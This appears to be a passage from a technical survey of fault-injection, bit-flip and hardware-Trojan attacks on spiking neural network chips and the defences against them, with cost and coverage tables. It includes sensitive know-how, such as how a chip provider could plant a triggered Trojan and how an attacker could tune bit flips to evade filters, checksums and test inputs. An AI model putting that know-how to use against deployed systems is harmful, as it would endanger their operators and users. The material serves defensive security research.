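The risk of accidental activation is also uncertain. None of the gesture recordings produced the trigger pattern, but they last only about 32 minutes in total. A device in daily use would run much longer, and a single accidental match would turn the Trojan on. The latch should lose its state when the power goes off, so a restart might return the classifier to normal until the pattern occurs again.

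### What each attacker needs

| | NeuroAttack | Trojan by Raptis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High spike count in one neuron | Exact ten-step pattern in one neuron |
| Effect | Inverts selected weight bits | Makes that neuron fire constantly |
| Duration | Part of the triggering input | All later inputs |
| Attacker | Party in the supply chain that knows all parameters | Chip provider that also trains the network |
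| Knowledge before manufacture | Trained weights and their place in memory | None about the network |
| Closest test | Conventional networks; one image in a simulated SNN | SNN on an FPGA |

NeuroAttack requires the attacker to know the trained weights before the factory makes the chip, because the extra circuits are built to invert particular bits. If the owner later retrains the network, those bits may no longer matter. Venceslai acknowledges that the attack would be difficult on reconfigurable chips such as Loihi and TrueNorth, and limits its scope to chips built for one known application.

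In the scenario by Raptis and colleagues, the provider avoids this problem by fitting the network to the Trojan. During design, the provider adds the Trojan circuit to an arbitrary hardware neuron. A client later sends a dataset and a network design for training. The provider trains the network, finds its most damaging neuron and uses a manipulated compiler to assign that neuron to the prepared hardware neuron. Finally, the provider programs the trigger pattern into the chip.

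The hardware Trojan requires a client who trusts one company with the data, the training, the compiler and the chip. That company could instead train the network to misbehave on a secret input, a software backdoor that needs no extra circuit. But the client receives the trained network and could examine it for a backdoor, whereas the hardware Trojan leaves no trace there.

*HAMLOCK* (2025) combines the two approaches in conventional networks. The attacker slightly changes the model so that a few neurons produce unusually high values when the input contains the trigger, and a Trojan monitors the sign or exponent bits of those values. A spike has no sign or exponent bits, so a Trojan that monitors one neuron in an SNN has to track it over several time steps. Both spiking attacks therefore need a counter or a register.

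Other attacks install faults during manufacture and need no input trigger. Sorrentino and colleagues describe work by Chowdhury and colleagues on magnetic memory, in which small changes to the thickness of an insulating layer make selected bits flip. The flips increased errors on particular MNIST digits and left most others almost unaffected. A manufacturer could therefore build in a weight fault that harms only some classes, and its effect would appear on ordinary images of those classes.

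## Defences and what each one can detect

A detector that monitors a chip's supply voltage cannot detect an attacker's changes to stored weights or input images. Nagarajan and colleagues proposed such a detector, the dummy neuron, which adds about 1% to power use and 1% to area. Weights and inputs need other defences, and researchers have tested most weight defences only against random faults or only on conventional networks.

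### Protecting the supply voltage

The dummy neuron is the spare neuron described earlier, whose spike count should stay constant. Its own current driver sends it a 200-nanoampere pulse every 200 nanoseconds, or 500,000 pulses in each 100-millisecond sampling period. In circuit simulations, changes in the supply voltage shifted the spike count by at least 10% for both neuron designs, enough to raise an alarm.

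A short glitch could escape detection, because one that changes the firing rate by 20% must last 50 milliseconds to shift the count for the whole period by 10%. Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew of the detector and kept glitches short, or who aimed a laser away from the dummy neuron.

They also note that the method works only against local voltage changes, but don't explain why. On a shared supply at 0.8 V, a neuron without a leak should still fire about 17% less often. A global change may also disturb the circuits that count and compare the spikes.

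As long as the supply stays normal, a changed weight in another neuron or a crafted image does not affect the dummy neuron's pulses or threshold, so its spike count stays the same.

The same work includes circuits that limit the damage instead of detecting it. In the robust current driver, an amplifier holds a fixed reference voltage across a resistor, so the pulse current no longer depends on the supply voltage. The redesigned Axon Hillock neuron has one transistor that is much wider relative to its length, so the threshold changes less with the supply voltage. The reported accuracy loss with this redesign was only 3.49%.

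| Defence | What it protects | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy neuron | Detects a local voltage change | About 1% power, 1% area |
| Robust current driver | Pulse strength | 3% power |
| Resized transistor | Threshold, Axon Hillock neuron | 25% power |
| Comparator | Threshold, Axon Hillock neuron | 11% power |
| Bandgap voltage reference | Threshold, voltage-amplifier neuron | 65% area for 200 neurons |

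A larger chip could share one bandgap reference among many more neurons, which would reduce its relative overhead. The output of the circuit that Nagarajan and colleagues cite varies by only 0.56% for supply voltages between 0.85 and 1 V, but their attacks used 0.8 and 1.2 V, which are outside that range.

*Fault Injection Attacks in Spiking Neural Networks and Countermeasures* also tests changes to the network itself. Using 150 neurons per layer instead of 100 improved average accuracy under altered thresholds by 0.94%, while using 400 reduced it by 17.18%.

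### Error-correcting codes and checksums

An error-correcting code adds check bits, calculated from the data bits, to each word in memory. When the chip reads the word, it recalculates the check bits, and the pattern of mismatches gives the position of a single wrong bit. A common code adds eight check bits to every 64 data bits, which takes 12.5% more memory. It corrects one wrong bit per word and detects two.

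This works well against rare random errors. If one bit in 1,000 is wrong, only about 0.2% of the 72-bit words contain two or more errors, but that share rises to about 16% if one bit in 100 is wrong. Putra and colleagues argue against such codes for spiking chips because the codes use a lot of area and energy to correct a limited number of bits.

Codes should also help against a few chosen flips. The 13 flips that broke ResNet-18 were spread over 94 million bits, and the code would repair them all if each fell in a different word. An attacker who knew of the code would need at least two flips in the same word to prevent a repair, but a Rowhammer attacker may not find suitable memory cells there. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), which studies sign-bit flips in conventional networks, also notes that single-bit codes fix isolated flips but that protecting many parameters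 takes stronger codes with more overhead. *DeepNcode* (2024) encodes 4-bit and 8-bit weights to protect conventional networks against bit-flip attacks. None of these three works tested a code on an SNN.

A checksum can verify the computation as well as the memory. Suppose one row of a crossbar holds weights of 0.20 and 0.50, which feed two neurons, and an extra column stores their sum, 0.70. When the row's input fires, the outputs of the two columns should add up to the output of the extra column. If a fault raises the first weight to 0.84, the two outputs add up to 1.34, which is 0.64 more than the extra column's output.

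A second extra column can locate the error. It stores the first weight plus twice the second, or 1.20. The same calculation on the faulty outputs gives 1.84, again 0.64 too much. Because the two discrepancies are equal, the error is in the first column. An error in the second column would have made the second discrepancy twice the first. The chip can then subtract 0.64 from the first column's output.

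Sorrentino and colleagues describe a design with two checksum blocks for memristor and ferroelectric crossbars. It recovered over 90% of the model's accuracy and caused a moderate delay. They report no test against changes chosen by an attacker. Several errors in one row could mislead a scheme like the one above, and an attacker who knew of it could also try to alter the checksum cells.

A chip can also calculate a short fingerprint, or hash, of its stored weights and compare it with a protected reference. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* cites HASHTAG, one such method for detecting fault injection in conventional networks while they run. A suitable hash should detect almost any changed bit, whether the change is random or chosen by an attacker, but it can't repair the weight.

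A check's timing and coverage also limit what it can detect. A bit flip keeps doing damage until the next check, and a laser fault during a flash read leaves the stored bits intact, so a later check finds nothing. A check that covers only the weights misses flips in thresholds or biases. On a chip that learns in use, the weights change legitimately, so the reference must be updated to match.

### Limiting weights and keeping copies

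Weight bounding checks whether each weight is within a plausible range, so it doesn't require the weight's correct value. In *SoftSNN*, Putra and colleagues set the limit at the largest weight in the undamaged network. A circuit at each connection replaces any weight at or above the limit with zero, the limit itself or a common weight from the undamaged network. Another circuit blocks a neuron's spikes if the neuron's potential stays at or above the threshold for two clock cycles, which indicates that the reset has failed.

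Tests of this defence used simulated SNNs with random faults in both weights and neurons. With faults in a tenth of the possible locations, a 900-neuron MNIST network lost less than 3% of its accuracy. The added circuits increased running time by less than 6%, energy by less than 60% and area by 14% to 18%. Running the network three times and taking a majority vote also preserved accuracy, but about tripled the running time and energy use.

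Bounding with a limit of 0.30 would catch only some bit flips in the example neuron's weight of 0.20. Flipping bit 5 or bit 6 raises the weight to 0.52 or 0.84, above the limit. Flipping bit 3 gives 0.28, which passes and doubles the number of spikes. Clearing bit 4 gives 0.04, and flipping the sign bit gives −1.08. Both values silence the neuron, and both pass because the circuit checks only for values that are too high.

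This gap matters less in Putra and colleagues' networks, where all trained weights are positive and increases do the most harm. A directly trained network would need a minimum weight as well as a maximum. An attacker who knew these limits could choose only flips that keep the weights within them. This would probably take more flips, but Putra and colleagues didn't test flips chosen by an attacker.

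Majority voting can also protect individual bits. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* suggests keeping several copies of each sign bit. With three copies, an 8-bit weight needs two more bits, or 25% more memory. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. An attacker has to flip two copies of the same bit, which doubles the number of flips and may be impossible if the memory has no flippable cells in the right places.

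Protecting only the most important weights takes fewer resources than protecting all of them. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* tested this on conventional networks against the gradient-guided search of Rakin and colleagues. Protecting about 100 weights in ResNet-18 reduced the attack's damage from 88.87% to 58.83%, and protecting about 100,000, or 1% of the weights, prevented it entirely. In MobileNet-V2, the attack still caused 44.30% damage when 1% of the weights were protected. An attacker who knew which weights were protected could target the others. The paper also reports that its sign-bit attack fully or largely bypassed the existing defences it was tested against.

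Running the network three times and taking a vote doesn't help if every run uses the same corrupted weight, since all three then give the same wrong answer. The method works in *SoftSNN* because the chip reloads its parameters for each run and the random faults affect only the registers next to the neurons. It would not correct a bit flip in the memory that supplies those registers.

Spyrou, El-Sayed and colleagues, in *Neuron Fault Tolerance in Spiking Neural Networks*, triplicated only the output neurons, which according to Sorrentino and colleagues make up 0.57% of the neurons in one network and 0.04% in the other. For the hidden layers, Spyrou, El-Sayed and colleagues combined fault detection with dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons so the network learns not to depend on any one of them. They simulated neuron faults, not weight flips chosen by an attacker. Triplicated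 neurons would correct a weight fault only if each copy had its own stored weights.

### Training with faults

Fault-aware training exposes the network to simulated faults while it learns. Spyrou and colleagues suggest inserting temporary faults during training and removing them at the end. *Training-Time Fault Injector for Spiking Neural Networks* (Ulucay, 2025) presents a tool for this kind of work. The method makes the network more tolerant of faults but does not detect them. It requires more training but no extra hardware.

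The best results on SNNs are those already described for *EnforceSNN*, where retrained networks lost no accuracy with up to one wrong bit in 1,000. Those errors were random. Training of this kind chooses weights that keep the average loss low:

minimise the average over random F of L(w + F)

where F is the change that the faults make to the weights w. An attacker instead looks for the worst change possible with k flips:

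maximise L(w + F) over all F with at most k flips

A network can do well under random faults and badly under deliberately chosen flips, because the worst combinations of flips are so rare that random faults almost never include them. Training could include flips found by a gradient-guided search, but this would require a new search whenever the weights changed much. None of the SNN experiments described here tested fault-aware training against chosen flips.

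### Test inputs that expose critical faults

A device can check itself by running an input with a known correct output and comparing the result. Most faults don't change the network's answer, so the test needs inputs that reveal the critical ones. *Compact Functional Testing for Neuromorphic Computing Circuits* (El-Sayed, Spyrou and colleagues, 2023) ranks samples from a dataset by how many faults they are likely to expose. About ten high-ranked samples revealed nearly all the critical faults. The paper demonstrates the method on two simulated SNNs and on neuromorphic hardware.

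Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2024), in *Minimum Time Maximum Fault Coverage Testing of Spiking Neural Networks*, instead generate a special input that lasts about as long as a few dataset samples and also exposes nearly all the faults. Generating the test takes hours, compared with days for earlier methods, and running it takes seconds instead of minutes, so a device in use could repeat it regularly.

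Such a test would catch a lasting weight fault that changes the network's output on the test input, but not a fault that disappears before the test starts. It also can't detect input noise, because it replaces the camera's input with its own. Even if the test has high coverage of modelled faults, an attacker who knew it could search for a set of flips that leaves the network's output on the test input unchanged while disrupting its responses to other inputs. Neither paper appears to have tested this.

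### Filtering events

A common way to clean event-camera recordings is to delete any event that has no recent neighbour. Real movement usually triggers several nearby pixels within a short time, whereas sensor noise often produces isolated events. This filter should remove some of the events that an attacker adds, but it can't restore deleted events or move shifted ones back. It would also let through a dense patch of false events, because each one has recent neighbours.

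An attacker who knew about the filter could adapt the attack to it. The sparse dynamic attack already measures the effect of every candidate flip, so the attacker would only need to filter the recording before each measurement. Flips that the filter removes would then show no effect, and the attack would drop them. This is inferred from how the two methods work, not from a test.

### Training against manipulated images

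Adversarial training looks for the most harmful small change to each training image and teaches the network to classify the changed image correctly:

minimise over w the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner search usually takes a few PGD steps, which slows training but adds no computation when the network is in use. Some versions, called regularised adversarial training, also add a penalty that limits how much a change in the input can grow as it passes through the network.

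*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* adds a method called Threshold Guarding Optimization (TGO), which targets neurons close to their threshold. During training, a penalty applies to any neuron whose potential V is less than a set distance d from the threshold θ:

penalty = max(0, d − |V − θ|)

With d = 0.2, the example neuron has a penalty of 0.137 at step 6, where its potential is 0.937, and none at step 1. The penalty's weight in the training loss starts at zero and rises, so the network can learn the task before the penalty becomes strong. TGO reduced the number of neurons near their threshold by about 40%.

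The second part of TGO adds random noise to every potential. Without this noise, a disturbance of 0.07 at step 6 is certain to make the example neuron fire. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the neuron has a 38% chance of firing even when undisturbed, and the disturbance raises that chance to 51%, so the attacker can make a spike more likely but cannot guarantee it.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network with four time steps. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255, while adversarial training used changes of 2/255.

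| Training | Clean images | One-step attack (FGSM) | 40-step attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.32% | 14.05% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary with TGO | 88.79% | 51.40% | 0.45% |
| Adversarial | 91.32% | 39.14% | 12.93% |
| Adversarial with TGO | 88.16% | 63.03% | 20.11% |
| Regularised adversarial | 91.44% | 42.02% | 14.18% |
| Regularised adversarial with TGO | 87.33% | 69.16% | 33.13% |

TGO lowered clean accuracy by three to five percentage points. Without adversarial training, it gave almost no protection against the 40-step attack. Even the best network misclassified two thirds of the images under that attack.

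These attacks were white-box, so the attacker already knew everything about the defence when it was adversarial training alone. TGO's random noise requires a more careful attack, because a gradient from a single run may be misleading. The paper therefore includes a test that averages over three random runs, on CIFAR-100 with a network that scored 64.49% on clean images. After seven iterations of Auto-PGD, a network trained with TGO and adversarial training kept 18.93% accuracy, compared with 14.48% for an earlier method. This advantage had almost disappeared after 40 iterations, when the two had 7.53% and 7.20%.

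Three runs are few for averaging out noise, and attacks with stronger gradients might lower the results further. TGO moves membrane potentials away from the threshold, which makes spikes harder to change but also weakens the attacker's gradient, because surrogate slopes are small far from the threshold. Wang and colleagues adapted the surrogate to each neuron's distance from the threshold when they showed that earlier tests had overstated robustness. None of the attacks reported for TGO does this.

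The paper's tests of each part alone give another reason for caution. On CIFAR-100 with regularised adversarial training, the threshold penalty alone reduced accuracy under the 40-step attack from 6.9% to 6.2%, while the noise alone raised it to 9.1%. The gain against this attack therefore came mainly from the noise. The paper claims that the defence adds no computation during use, but a chip that keeps this noise would need a source of random numbers.

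In *Robustify Spiking Neural Networks via Dominant Singular Deflation under Heterogeneous Training Vulnerability*, Zhang, Hu and Min (2026) found that a single training update on slightly different data can make a directly encoded SNN collapse. Their method removes the dominant component of each gradient so that training avoids solutions where a small change in the weights greatly increases the loss. They report better overall robustness than key earlier methods. Flatter solutions might also tolerate small weight faults, but that would need its own test.

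### Why Trojans need different checks

A hardware Trojan is part of the chip, so the stored weights may be correct even while it is active. The Trojan by Raptis and colleagues makes one neuron fire constantly without altering any weight, so a hash of the memory would still match its reference. NeuroAttack inverts weight bits after they leave the memory cell, so a check on the cells would not detect the change. An arithmetic checksum on the outputs might reveal the altered weights if it came after the Trojan circuit.

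The neuron protection in *SoftSNN* would probably miss the digital Trojan too. It monitors the comparison between potential and threshold, but the Trojan inserts its false spike later, between the neuron's controller and the circuit that sends out spikes.

Periodic test inputs can't expose a dormant Trojan unless they contain its trigger. The Trojan by Raptis and colleagues stays on once active, so the next test could reveal it. NeuroAttack's spike counter resets for each input, so a test that starts after the triggering image would give the correct output.

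Raptis and colleagues discuss several ways to find their Trojan but don't test them. One is to take the chip apart and photograph its layers. The Trojan neuron might stand out among otherwise identical ones, but the inspection is expensive and destroys the chip. An attacker who expected this inspection could build the same circuit into every core and enable only one.

The defender could also try to trigger the Trojan with test inputs. Raptis and colleagues estimate that covering every neuron and trigger pattern would take

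d × N × 2ᵈ

inputs, where d is the pattern length and N the number of neurons. For the N-MNIST network, with 1,790 neurons and patterns of up to ten steps, this comes to about 18.3 million. The formula seems to overcount, since there are only 2,046 different patterns of one to ten steps, or 3.7 million for all neurons. At two minutes each, generating those inputs one after another would still take about 14 years. Testing only critical neurons would save little, because 89% of this network's neurons are critical when they fire constantly. The defender would have to concentrate on the most damaging ones.

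The client could also compare the chip's power use or timing with that of a trusted chip, but may not have one. Even with one, a power increase of about 0.03% would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Measurements of heat or electromagnetic emissions may work better, because the Trojan's pattern checker runs all the time while most neurons are silent.

A chip could also monitor its neurons during use. Raptis and colleagues cite a method that counts spikes in each feature map and trains a classifier to recognise abnormal counts. It requires extra circuits to record the spikes. The method could detect a constantly firing neuron and stop the device before it acts on wrong answers, but only after the Trojan has become active. It might also detect Spike-PTSD when the attack silences most of a layer, though an attacker who knew about the monitor could try to keep the counts normal.

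In the table, "tested" means that an experiment or simulation measured the effect, and "argued" means that the effect follows from how the defence works. The tests used SNNs or spiking circuits unless the entry lists another target.

| Defence | Supply voltage | Random weight faults | Chosen weight flips | Input noise | Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy neuron | Detects local changes: tested | Misses: argued | Misses: argued | Misses: argued | Misses: argued |
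| Robust driver, resized transistors | Reduces damage: tested | No effect: argued | No effect: argued | No effect: argued | No effect: argued |
| Error-correcting code | No effect: argued | Corrects isolated flips: argued | Corrects isolated flips: argued | No effect: argued | Unknown |
| Crossbar checksums | Unknown | Corrects errors: tested on crossbars | Unknown | No effect: argued | May detect altered weights: argued |
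| Hash of stored weights | Misses: argued | Detects: argued | Detects: argued | Misses: argued | Misses: argued |
| Weight bounding and neuron protection | Unknown | Reduces damage: tested | Partial: argued | Unknown | Misses digital Trojan: argued |
| Three runs and a vote | Unknown | Corrects register faults: tested | Misses flips in main memory: argued | No effect: argued | Unknown |
| Protection of selected weights | No effect: argued | Unknown | Reduces damage: tested on conventional networks | No effect: argued | Unknown |
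| Fault-aware training | Unknown | Improves tolerance: tested | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Test inputs | Unknown | Detect lasting faults: tested | Unknown | Miss: argued | Miss dormant Trojans: argued |
| Event filtering | No effect: argued | No effect: argued | No effect: argued | Partial: argued | Unknown |
| Adversarial training, with or without TGO | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Reduces damage: tested | Unknown |
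| Neuron monitoring | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | May detect abnormal firing: argued | Detects after activation: argued |
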